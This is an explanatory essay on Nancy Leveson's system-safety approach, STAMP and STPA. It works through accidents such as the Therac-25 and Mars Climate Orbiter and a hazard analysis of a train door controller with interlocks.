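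Accidents caused by coding errors are easy to find. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks before its sister spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander. Ground software calculated the effect of the thrusters in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds its specification required. The figures were too small by a factor of about 4.5, and the spacecraft flew too deep into the Martian atmosphere. In August 2003, two threads in a power company's alarm software interfered with each other, and the alarms stopped. The operators didn't know how bad conditions were on their part of the grid, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software's maker said it had run for more than three million hours without anyone encountering the fault. The Therac-25 also had coding errors.

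A few exceptions don't refute "nearly all". The harder problem is how to classify accidents, because people can describe almost any coding error as a missing requirement. The alarm software's requirements, for instance, could have said that no two threads may change the same data at once. If such descriptions count, then requirements cause every software accident, and the claim is true by definition. It is fairer to ask whether the code broke a requirement written before the accident. By this rule, the reactor and MCAS support Leveson's claim, and the Climate Orbiter counts against it. Mars Polar Lander's code met the software requirements but broke the system requirements, so that accident supports her claim only if one uses the software requirements.

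There is good evidence that software has contributed to some very serious accidents by doing exactly what its requirements said, and better code would not have prevented them. Leveson goes further and concludes that reducing coding errors will have little impact on safety. This doesn't follow, even if few accidents come from coding errors today, because that may be the result of the great effort makers of critical software put into finding them. Her conclusion is more convincing as advice on where to direct additional effort in an industry that already checks its code carefully.

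### Whether "failure" is too narrow a word

Most people would say that the touchdown software failed. The JPL board describes a "software error", even though its members knew that the sentence about 12 metres was missing from the programmers' document. Saying that nothing failed seems to excuse a bad result on the grounds that the document was bad.

Many researchers on dependable computing define failure more broadly. In 2004, Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues wrote that a system fails when its service deviates from correct service, and that this can happen because the specification doesn't properly describe what the system is for. By their definition, the reactor's control system and MCAS both failed. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "failure" means. Someone who uses the broad definition can accept everything Leveson says about the three accidents except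 that no component failed.

The narrow definition is easier for testers to apply, because they only have to compare each result with a written requirement. Under the broad definition, they would also have to count every case in which the requirement was wrong, and they can't identify those cases from the requirement itself.

Using the word "failure" narrowly also helps engineers choose a remedy. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson complained about fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes, in which one box is labeled only "Software fails". An engineer who sees that box is likely to give it a small probability or add a backup. In the reactor, a second computer with the same instructions would also have kept the flow of cooling water low. The useful label would have been "computer holds the cooling water at a low flow after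 the catalyst has gone in", because an engineer can look for every way that could happen, including while all the equipment is working.

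## Leveson's argument that safety is a matter of control

Leveson wants engineers to look for the ways a system could reach a hazardous state, and to start before there is anything to test. Her reasons appear across several books and papers and can be combined into one argument with four premises.

1. Nobody can try complex software in all its states.
2. A system can have an accident even if every part of it meets its requirements.
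3. Safety depends on how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings, so it is a property of the whole system.
4. Engineers make many of the decisions that determine safety early in a design, and checks near the end can't repair those decisions cheaply.

Leveson concludes that engineers have to build safety in from the concept stage, while they are still deciding what the system will do and which parts will do it.

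This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the state space. If testers at the chemical plant could have tried every input sequence and checked every output correctly against the requirements, they would have confirmed that the computer always left the controls unchanged after a fault, and the reactor would still have overheated.

But the first premise is needed to answer a different proposal, that engineers test the whole system for hazards and ignore the requirements. If testers had unlimited tests, a perfect simulation of the plant and a complete list of hazards, they could find every way an accident could happen. Only the fourth premise would then give engineers a reason to start early.

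One good example is enough to support the second premise, and the reactor is one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that safety is a property of the whole system and that late repairs are expensive.

To support her claim about late repairs, Leveson cites an estimate by two earlier writers on system safety, Frola and Miller, that 70 to 80 per cent of the most critical safety decisions are made during early concept development. She doesn't explain how they counted decisions, so the figure is best read as experienced judgement. Her account of what happens in practice is more persuasive. Early on, designers may know only that a function is "safety-critical", so they add redundancy or safety margins without knowing whether these will help. The detailed safety analysis comes later, as criticism of a finished design. By then, starting again is usually impractical, so the designers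 defend the design or patch it.

Software is a partial exception because it is easy to change, as the repairs to the Mars lander's code and to MCAS showed. But the MCAS repair relied on a second sensor that the aircraft already had. If a railway learns after delivery that its trains need a speed sensor that works independently of the wheels, it has to refit every train. The premise is therefore strongest for decisions about which parts a system has and what each part is responsible for.

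### Safety as an emergent property

Scientists often study a complicated thing by taking it apart. This works if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and if the parts interact in simple ways. *Systems theory* developed in the 1930s and 1940s for cases where these conditions don't hold. Norbert Wiener applied it to control and communication, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy to biology.

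Leveson borrows a division of systems into three kinds from systems theory. Some systems have so few interactions that engineers can analyse them in pairs. Others, such as a gas, have a huge number of parts that behave randomly enough for averages to describe them. The third kind, which includes living things, societies and complex software, has too many interactions to analyse completely and too much structure for averages to describe. The claim about software is too sweeping as a general rule, since statistical testing did work for the shutdown system at Sizewell B, but it is more plausible for an airliner or a railway.

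An *emergent property* belongs to a whole and has no meaning for any one part. Leveson's example is the shape of an apple, which the cells produce together but no single cell has. She thinks safety is also an emergent property. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens on a test bench, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing the system around it, as with the automatic door.

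Safety and reliability differ less sharply than this suggests, because reliability also depends on conditions of use. Leveson concedes in a footnote that calling reliability a property of components is an oversimplification. Her argument depends only on the claim that engineers cannot determine a system's safety by examining a single component. On this view, testing single components is still useful, but engineers must first study the whole system to learn what each component must never do.

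### Safety constraints

Leveson presented her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004. In most older models, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next, and engineers try to prevent accidents by breaking the chain. STAMP is based on *safety constraints*, the limits on behaviour that must hold for the system to avoid a hazard. In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces one of these constraints.

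Constraints for the parts come from constraints on the whole, by way of design decisions. For the chemical reactor, Leveson derives them like this:

1. The temperature in the reactor must stay below a certain level.
2. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow through the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor.
3. They decide that a computer will operate the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

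The programmers never received the third constraint. If they had, a tester could have checked the software against it without a reactor.

The designers could also have chosen a mechanical interlock that held the catalyst valve shut until the water valve opened. Leveson calls this a *passive* control, because it works by being there. An *active* control has to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before anyone gets hurt. Active controls can do more, weigh less and work over long distances, but they can go wrong in more ways. Designers choose between passive and active controls early, which is another reason to think about hazards at that stage.

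### The control structure

People and organisations enforce constraints too. STAMP arranges people, organisations and machines in a hierarchy called the *control structure*. Each level sends commands or rules to the level below and receives feedback about whether these are working.

One of Leveson's examples is drinking water in Ontario, Canada, where *E. coli* bacteria contaminated the town of Walkerton's supply. The provincial government has to set up regulators, give them resources and check that they do their job. The local utility has to add enough chlorine to kill bacteria and measure how much chlorine remains. That measurement gives quick feedback about possible contamination. Laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but takes longer, and people may keep drinking the water until the result arrives.

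A full model has one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to tell airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and the airlines have to report what actually happens. Professional culture or self-interest can also enforce a constraint, as long as somebody is responsible for it, so STAMP doesn't require a government regulator or strict orders from above.

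### What a controller needs

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. For the train's door controller, they are:

1. A goal: the door must stay closed while the train is moving.
2. A means of action: the controller can run the door motor.
3. A model: its memory records whether the train is moving and whether the door is open, and its program contains rules for how these can change.
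4. Feedback: sensors report the train's speed and the door's position.

The third item is the *process model*, the controller's representation of the current state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's model may be just two numbers, the current temperature and the desired one. An air traffic controller's model has to include many aircraft and where each one is going. A refinery manager needs a model of how well staff are maintaining the safety equipment. People who supervise automation need models of both the process and the automation's behaviour. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked.

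When a train has stopped at a platform and the driver presses "open", the door controller's memory shows that the train is stopped and the door is closed. Its *control algorithm*, the rules for choosing a command, allows the door to open in that state, so the controller runs the door motor. The door slides back, and a switch on the frame signals that it is open. The controller updates its memory and cuts power to the wheels until the switch signals that the door has closed.

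### What can go wrong in a control loop

Any part of this loop can let the door open at the wrong time, and Leveson classifies the causes of accidents by where in the loop they arise.

The controller may receive bad instructions from the level above. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots used jam-resistant radios and had orders to switch to an ordinary mode for a list of aircraft types that couldn't receive those signals. The list left out Black Hawks, so the helicopter crews couldn't hear the pilots.

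The control algorithm may be wrong from the start or become wrong when conditions change. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later used pacemakers in children, and the original safety analysis no longer applied.

Leveson considers a mismatch between the process model and reality the most common cause of component interaction accidents. Mars Polar Lander's memory, for instance, probably recorded a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air. The model may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, a control panel indicated that a valve had moved when it hadn't, because the wiring monitored the power to the valve and not its position. The operators then acted sensibly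 based on this false information.

A correct command may not take effect because the motor jams, the power goes off or the signal gets lost. STAMP includes ordinary component failures in this category, but an investigator who uses it also has to ask why the component failed and why nothing else kept the failure from causing harm.

Two controllers may also conflict, or each may leave a job to the other. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave contradictory instructions. One crew obeyed the system and the other obeyed the controller. If both had obeyed the same source, the aircraft would have missed each other. A Milstar military satellite was lost because of a typing error in a data file for its launch rocket. Nobody had tested the software with the real file, because each group involved in testing thought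 another group was doing it.

These flaws lead the controller to give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give a command too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. The exception is when a correct command doesn't take effect. This classification is less developed for human controllers. Leveson says that context strongly affects people's decisions, but in 2011 she thought it was too early to classify those influences.

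### Drift toward higher risk

A control structure that works when a system enters service may not work five years later. Jens Rasmussen, the Danish researcher whose ideas Leveson builds on, argued in 1997 that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to move gradually toward the limits of safe behaviour. This can happen without anyone deciding to take a large risk. People in different departments each find a cheaper or faster way to do their own work, and each change looks reasonable to the person who makes it, but none of them can easily see how much of the safety margin the others have used up.

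On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a crew member had the job of closing the bow doors, and the first officer was meant to stay on deck until they were closed. To keep to the schedule, first officers commonly went back to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings. On the day of the accident in 1987, the ship was sailing from Zeebrugge in Belgium, which was not on its usual route. The loading ramp there couldn't reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The captain left port thinking the doors were shut, but they were open, and the ferry capsized.

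Drift can also make several protections fail together. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the refrigeration system, flare tower, gas scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action when toxic gas escaped in December 1984. If five protections were each out of service one day in 20, for independent reasons, all five would be out together on one day in 3.2 million, or about once in 8,800 years. But if the same budget cuts disabled all five, they might stay out together for months. Leveson reports that the plant had put off maintenance, reduced its workforce and stopped the refrigeration, and that a similar leak had happened the year before.

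A single test before release therefore can't settle whether a system is safe. Suppose that a train's door controller passes every test with a clean door sensor and a driver who checks the platform before pressing "open". Two years later, the railway cleans the sensors half as often, and drivers under pressure to save time have stopped checking. The test results still hold for the software, but the system as a whole has changed. A good record in service can be misleading too. The military operation in northern Iraq was poorly coordinated, but people on the spot worked around this, and it ran for more than three years without an incident before the helicopters were shot down.

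Leveson concludes that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, and that engineers can predict this and either prevent it by design or detect it from early warning signs. Her evidence is mostly a series of accidents, which is a biased sample because organisations that noticed the drift and corrected it rarely appear in accident reports. She does describe one success, the US Navy's submarine safety programme SUBSAFE. She also claims that if the actual trigger hadn't caused the loss, something else would have. This is hard to check for any one accident, and Rasmussen said only that it was "very likely". But the case against relying on one test depends only on the weaker claim that drift happens often enough to matter, which the examples support well.

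### Perrow's normal accidents

If drift and unexpected interactions are common, better design may not be able to control them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features. *Interactive complexity* means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. *Tight coupling* means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Extra safety devices may make things worse because they add interactions. Perrow also thought such systems were hard to run, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict central control.

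Leveson agrees with much of Perrow's argument. She used his term "system accident" before she began writing about "component interaction accidents," and she too warns that redundancy can add risk by adding complexity. But she argues that engineers don't have to accept dangerous interactions between components, and can prevent such accidents by reducing or eliminating those interactions. She points out that accident rates for high-pressure steam engines fell rapidly once engineers understood how boilers worked.

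Leveson's answer to the dilemma about central control is to separate the parts of a system so that a local decision has only local effects. She developed it in reply to a different group of researchers, who study organisations with unusually few accidents and credit this to the judgement of front-line workers. On an aircraft carrier, she notes, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, which is nearly always safe because the pilot can fly around again and there is usually little other traffic. At a busy city airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft dangerously close to others taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't solve that problem alone, but an airport can change its procedures or runways.

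Perrow's conclusion is also compatible with large improvements in safety. Suppose that 500 plants each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident in any year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 92 per cent. If better design cuts each plant's risk to a tenth, that chance falls to about 22 per cent. Leveson doesn't promise to eliminate accidents. In *Safety III* (2020), a reply to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, she writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen and prevented.

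The remaining disagreement is over whether a particular control removes more danger than its complexity adds. An interlock between two valves almost certainly does. The answer is less clear for a large automated system whose controls are complex software, and Perrow's warning is strongest there. Leveson admits that engineers now build systems too complex for them to understand fully, and they can't enforce a constraint that nobody has thought of. They could build a simpler system or build none at all, as Perrow recommended for nuclear power. Leveson accepts that not building a system may sometimes be the best way to enforce a constraint.

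### Whether "inadequate control" explains too much

STAMP may also seem to explain accidents too easily. Leveson says that in any accident, either a controller did not enforce the safety constraints or it gave appropriate commands that were not followed. These options cover every case. A safety constraint is by definition a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazard, so any accident that comes from a hazard means some constraint was violated. An investigator can always name that constraint afterwards and call the control inadequate, so no accident could prove the model wrong.

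This would be a serious fault in a scientific theory of why accidents happen. But Leveson mainly offers STAMP as a guide to what investigators and designers should look for, and she argues that the usual alternative, finding a single "root cause", is arbitrary. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used "R" for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including the pilot's haste, the airline's training, the design of the computer and the lack of an international standard for such databases. An investigator who wants a root cause can stop at any of them. An analyst using STAMP doesn't look for one and has to examine every level of the control structure.

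This is a good reply, because a framework can be useful without being refutable. Double-entry bookkeeping can't be refuted either, but it helps accountants find missing money. The model also leads to claims that can be refuted, such as that safety margins shrink under cost pressure.

Leveson's early evidence for the framework's usefulness is weaker. In 2004 she described her evaluation as informal. She and her colleagues had applied STAMP to the helicopter shootdown, the Milstar loss and the Walkerton contamination, and found more causes than the official reports did. But an analyst who already knows the outcome can easily produce a long list of causes, and most organisations have unclear responsibilities and poor feedback somewhere, including those that never have an accident. The evidence would be more convincing if people who used STAMP on a new design found real hazards that users of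 older methods missed, without also raising many false alarms.

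## How hazard analysis and design take the place of exhaustive testing

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for applying STAMP to a design before an accident happens. An analyst using STPA starts from a bad result and works backwards, asking which states of the system lead to it, which commands could cause those states, and why a controller might give such a command, whereas a tester runs the software on chosen inputs and looks for a bad result. The train's door controller is small enough to illustrate the whole method.

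### From losses to constraints

The loss to prevent is the death or injury of passengers or staff. Leveson says the doors can contribute to it by hitting someone, letting someone fall out, or trapping people in a dangerous carriage. She breaks these down into six hazards for the door system and sets a constraint for each.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The train starts with a door open | The train must be unable to move with any door open |
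| A door opens while the train is moving | Doors must stay closed while the train is moving |
| A door opens away from the platform | A door may open only when the train has stopped in line with a platform, unless there is an emergency |
| A door closes on someone | The doorway must be clear before the door starts to close |
| A door hits an obstruction and doesn't reopen, or reopens and doesn't close again | An obstructed door must reopen so that someone can clear it, then close by itself |
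| Nobody can open the doors to escape between stations | There must be a way to open the doors anywhere in an emergency, once the train has stopped |

No tool can produce such a list, which depends on people who know railways. Leveson says no set of hazards is right or wrong, and the people with a stake in the system either agree on it or don't. Regulators sometimes decide for them. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires makers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear explosion after an accident. Leveson thinks listing hazards is usually easy and that most mistakes happen in later steps. This is more plausible for railways, which have had carriage doors for well over a century, than for a new kind of machine.

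The wording in the table resolves most of the conflict between the platform rule and the evacuation rule. The doors never open while the train is moving. Once it has stopped, they open at a platform, or anywhere in an emergency.

But somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency. Letting any passenger declare one would allow a prankster to open the doors onto a track where another train is approaching, but if only the driver can declare one, a driver who has collapsed leaves everyone trapped. One compromise is a handle beside each door that stops the train, alerts the driver and the control room, and unlocks the door 20 seconds after the train has stopped, which gives the control room time to halt other trains nearby. In a fire, that delay would keep passengers in the smoke for longer, so the designers should write down why they accepted it. Part of this solution is outside the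 door controller, so nobody could have found it by studying the door software alone.

### Finding the unsafe commands

The analyst next draws the control structure. At the top, the railway's managers write the operating rules and receive incident reports. The control room directs the drivers, and each driver presses the door buttons. The door controller runs the door motor and gives or withholds permission for the train to move. Sensors report the train's speed, its position at the platform, any obstruction in the doorway and whether the door is closed. Maintenance staff look after the sensors.

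For each command, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. This table shows the answers for the door controller.

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Passengers can't leave a stopped train that is on fire | The train is moving, or has stopped away from a platform with no emergency | The door opens just before the train stops | The motor stops early and leaves a gap too narrow to escape through |
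| Close the door | The door is still open when the train starts | Someone is in the doorway | The door starts to close while people are still getting off | The motor keeps pushing against a trapped passenger |
| Allow the train to move | The train can't leave a burning tunnel | A door is open | Permission comes before the door has fully closed | Permission continues after a door reopens |

The table leaves out mistakes that do no harm, such as keeping the doors shut for a few extra seconds at a platform. Order matters most when commands cancel each other. Leveson describes a missile-defence example in which the command to disable firing should come last, but the command to enable it could arrive afterwards and leave the launcher ready to fire.

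Each unsafe entry becomes a constraint on the controller, and the wording needs care. In one of Leveson's examples, a door protects people from a high-energy power source. She requires that the power be off whenever the door is *not closed*. Requiring it to be off "when the door is open" would leave out the case where the controller has no information on whether the door is open.

John Thomas, one of her students, devised a procedure for going through all such combinations. Suppose three facts matter for the command to open the train door: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Each can be yes, no or unknown, so there are 3^3 = 27 combinations. In nine, the train is moving and the door must stay shut. In another nine, it is unknown whether the train is moving. At a platform, the controller can safely treat the train as moving and make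 the passengers wait. But in a fire, that rule would keep everyone inside if the speed sensor were broken, so the emergency handle has to work without the controller.

A controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and this analysis sorts them into 27 groups. This greatly reduces the work of deciding what the program should do, but it doesn't show that the program does it. The analyst may also have left out a relevant fact, such as which side of the train the platform is on, and could then check all 27 groups without noticing that the doors might open on the wrong side.

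### How an unsafe command could come about

These constraints may be enough for a simple system, but Leveson recommends also working out how each unsafe command could still occur. She returns to the chemical reactor to explain why. Suppose the programmers do receive the rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve. The software gives the commands in the right order, but the water valve sticks. Unless a sensor confirms that water is flowing, the software adds the catalyst and the reactor overheats as before.

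For the train, take the command to open the door while the train is moving. The analyst goes round the control loop and looks for causes at each point:

- The developers never received the constraint, or they coded it wrongly.
- The controller's memory shows that the train has stopped when it hasn't. The wheels may have locked on an icy rail, a broken wire may look like a reading of zero, or the computer may have restarted and assumed that the train was standing still.
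- The command was safe when the controller gave it, but a sticking relay delayed it until the train had left.
- A guard's panel in the last carriage can also open the doors, and the guard and the driver each think the other has checked.

Each cause suggests a more specific constraint. The program must treat a missing speed reading as "moving", and must start up in that state. An open command must lapse if the door hasn't moved within two seconds. Only one panel may control the doors at a time. For ice, the program can check whether the measured speed fell faster than the brakes could have slowed the train. If the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it takes about 17 seconds to stop from 60 km/h, so a drop to zero within one second means the wheels have locked.

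The method depends most on the analyst's imagination at this step. Leveson lists the places in a control loop where things can go wrong, which helps, but the list doesn't name specific causes such as ice, so the analyst has to think of those. She recommends doing the analysis while the design is still on paper because, she notes, it is much easier to write software that gives commands in a safe order than to prove afterwards that existing software always does.

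### Choosing a remedy

Leveson ranks eliminating the hazard as the best remedy. If that isn't practical, designers should make the hazard less likely, then keep it from leading to a loss, and finally limit the damage. For the power source behind a cover, they could run the circuit through the cover, so that opening it breaks the circuit and no controller has to detect that the cover is open.

The train's designers could eliminate the danger of doors opening between stations by putting the door motors on the platforms, so that nothing on the train could open a door. But this would make a fire much more dangerous, because passengers couldn't get out. The next best option is to make a door less likely to open at speed, for instance with better speed sensing or an interlock. If a door does open, the train can brake at once and sound an alarm, which may prevent a fall. If someone falls anyway,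 an automatic warning can stop other trains before they reach that stretch of track.

Every remedy needs its own analysis. Leveson suggests adding a light to the power source to show whether the power is off, but notes that bulbs burn out. The light should therefore be on when it is safe to reach in, so that people will stay away if the bulb has burned out. She also wants designers to record why they chose a weaker remedy over a stronger one, because someone who later changes the design will need to know.

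### What an interlock saves

Suppose the railway wants to be sure that a door will open while the train is at speed less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing the controller alone would take 342,000 years of failure-free running on one train.

The designers could instead put two extra contacts in the wire to the door motor, in series with the relay that the controller operates. Each contact closes only when its own sensor detects that the train has stopped, and neither sensor sends its signal through the controller. Whatever the software does, the motor can run only when all three contacts are closed.

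Like the old relay circuit, this one has no memory and only eight combinations, so a technician can try them all. The technician can also test it with broken parts. Each of the three contacts may be healthy, stuck open or stuck closed, which gives 27 conditions. Trying all eight combinations in each condition takes 216 tests, or less than four hours at one a minute. The tests would show that no single stuck contact lets the door open on a moving train. The controller's errors become dangerous only if both standstill contacts stick closed.

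The controller's burden is now much lighter. Suppose that the interlock fails to block a wrong command on one occasion in 100,000, and that the controller wrongly commands the door to open at speed once in 10,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the door opens at speed at a rate of

10^-4 × 10^-5 = 10^-9 an hour

Engineers can support the controller's figure with 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten trains running continuously would accumulate in 125 days. This design resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complex channel with a simple one, except that here the simple part is small enough to test completely.

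The interlock also makes some bugs harmless before anyone finds them. If a programmer forgets the brackets in the door-opening rule from the test coverage example, the program gives the wrong answer for six of the 16 combinations of inputs. In four of those the train is moving, and the interlock keeps the doors shut. In the other two the doors open although nobody has pressed the button, but the train has stopped and there is an emergency.

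### What can still defeat the interlock

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the controller and the interlock don't fail for the same reason. If every axle locks on ice, both standstill sensors and the controller's speed sensor may all read zero. Testing all 216 cases would not reveal this, because those tests check only what the circuit does with its contacts. A sensor on an axle without brakes, or a radar that measures speed over the ground, would give better protection than another sensor of the same kind.

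Someone also has to check for stuck contacts, because if one standstill contact sticks closed, the other still protects the doors and they keep working normally. Suppose each contact sticks closed once in 100,000 hours on average, independently of the other. If the train checks both every ten hours, the chance that both stick between two checks is about one in 100 million. If nobody checks them for 50,000 hours, the chance of being stuck is 39 per cent for each contact and 15 per cent for both together. A mechanic could also defeat the interlock in a minute by bridging the contacts with a wire to work on a door, and then forget to remove it.

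The interlock deals with only one of the six hazards. It doesn't keep a door from closing on someone, and a contact that sticks *open* would stop the motor from opening the door in a fire. That is another reason for an emergency handle that releases the door without the motor.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents are close to a natural experiment on interlocks, because some of the same faulty code also ran on a machine that had them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR had built the earlier Therac-20 around an older machine that could work without a computer. Adding a computer made the machine more convenient to use, and the companies kept the old protective circuits. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer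 from the start and left out many of these circuits, relying on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from earlier machines.

Both machines could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In X-ray mode, the Therac-25 fired electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, and a third position held only a mirror for lining up the patient. The basic hazard was therefore a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

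In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10^-11 without explaining where the number came from. It left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Supporting that probability with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 billion failure-free hours or treatments, depending on whether the figure was per hour or per treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. If all 2,700 hours were failure-free, they would support a claim of about one failure in 900 hours.

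Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The doses below are estimates, some from later simulations.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
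| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Perhaps 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications from the overdose, while terminally ill with cancer |

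In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor up to change the "x" to "e" for electrons. She was experienced and did this quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for changes only during the first part of that time. If she finished editing within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

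At the first Tyler accident, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. It also showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, a false reading that appeared because the overdose had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed a single key to proceed, as she did after the machine's many harmless stoppages, and the machine fired again. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineers then tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service, and four days later it overdosed the second man. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will. They found that it depended on how fast someone edited the data, and Hager had to practise before he was fast enough.

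The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the data in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the only damage was blown fuses.

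The second Yakima accident had a different cause. During setup, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, so it went back to zero after 255, and the software skipped the check on one pass in 256. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero and the turntable was still in the mirror position.

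In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, Leveson calls the Therac-25 software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. Even 30,000 correct treatments in a row would support only a claim that it fails no more than once in 10,000 treatments. She thinks standard testing would probably have missed the known errors because the design was too complicated to test well.

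After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a device to check the turntable's position separately from the computer, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985. AECL didn't install it. It suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the fault, and it claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more accidents followed. The recommended device, if it could block the beam, would probably have prevented the last one, which happened with the turntable in the mirror position. The device would also have had to compare the turntable's position with the strength of the beam to prevent the Tyler accidents.

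The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually pushed AECL to make both kinds of change. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, and others checked the turntable without relying on the software. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most critical code. He found no path through the code for beam scanning and energy selection that led to an error, but the code was too complex for him to be confident, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that nobody could be certain all the software errors were gone, but that he was confident the new protections would prevent a catastrophe.

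The same bug overdosed patients on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, because the older machine had hardware interlocks. This is strong evidence for keeping interlocks, though the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the machines differed in other ways and nobody published how many treatments each gave. The Therac-25 case also shows that listing hazards isn't enough. AECL's analysis already included the wrong energy and the wrong mode, but the company trusted software to prevent them.

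The Therac-25 accidents came from coding errors, whereas Leveson argues that most software-related accidents come from faulty requirements. She and Turner acknowledged that the accidents were unusual in this respect. They also criticised AECL for relying on tests of the whole machine, and wanted extensive testing of the separate software modules too. In her 2017 review, Leveson wrote that similar radiation overdoses had continued to occur.

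### What is left for testing

Hazard analysis helps testers choose what to test. They can use the table of unsafe commands to find tests that the ordinary requirements may not suggest, such as pressing "open" at every speed and checking that the door stays shut. They can use the scenarios to choose faults to create on purpose, such as cutting the speed sensor's wire, delaying its signal, or restarting the computer while the train is moving. These tests still cover only a tiny fraction of the program's states, but they concentrate on those the analyst believes are dangerous.

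Other tests check the assumptions behind the analysis. The designers assume that an axle without brakes keeps turning on a slippery rail, which they should test on a greased stretch of track. They also assume that passengers can find the emergency handle in smoke, which they should test in a trial with people. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme bases its safety decisions on this kind of evidence, facts verifiable from observations, measurements or tests. It doesn't accept probabilities of future events. Leveson reports that the Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none in the programme by 2017. SUBSAFE also includes many other measures, such as regular audits, so its record doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

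An assumption can also stop being true, as one did when doctors began using pacemakers in children. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, recommends recording each assumption where engineers will see it when they make changes. If a railway replaces its brakes or starts using shorter platforms, the engineers can find the parts of the door analysis they have to redo.

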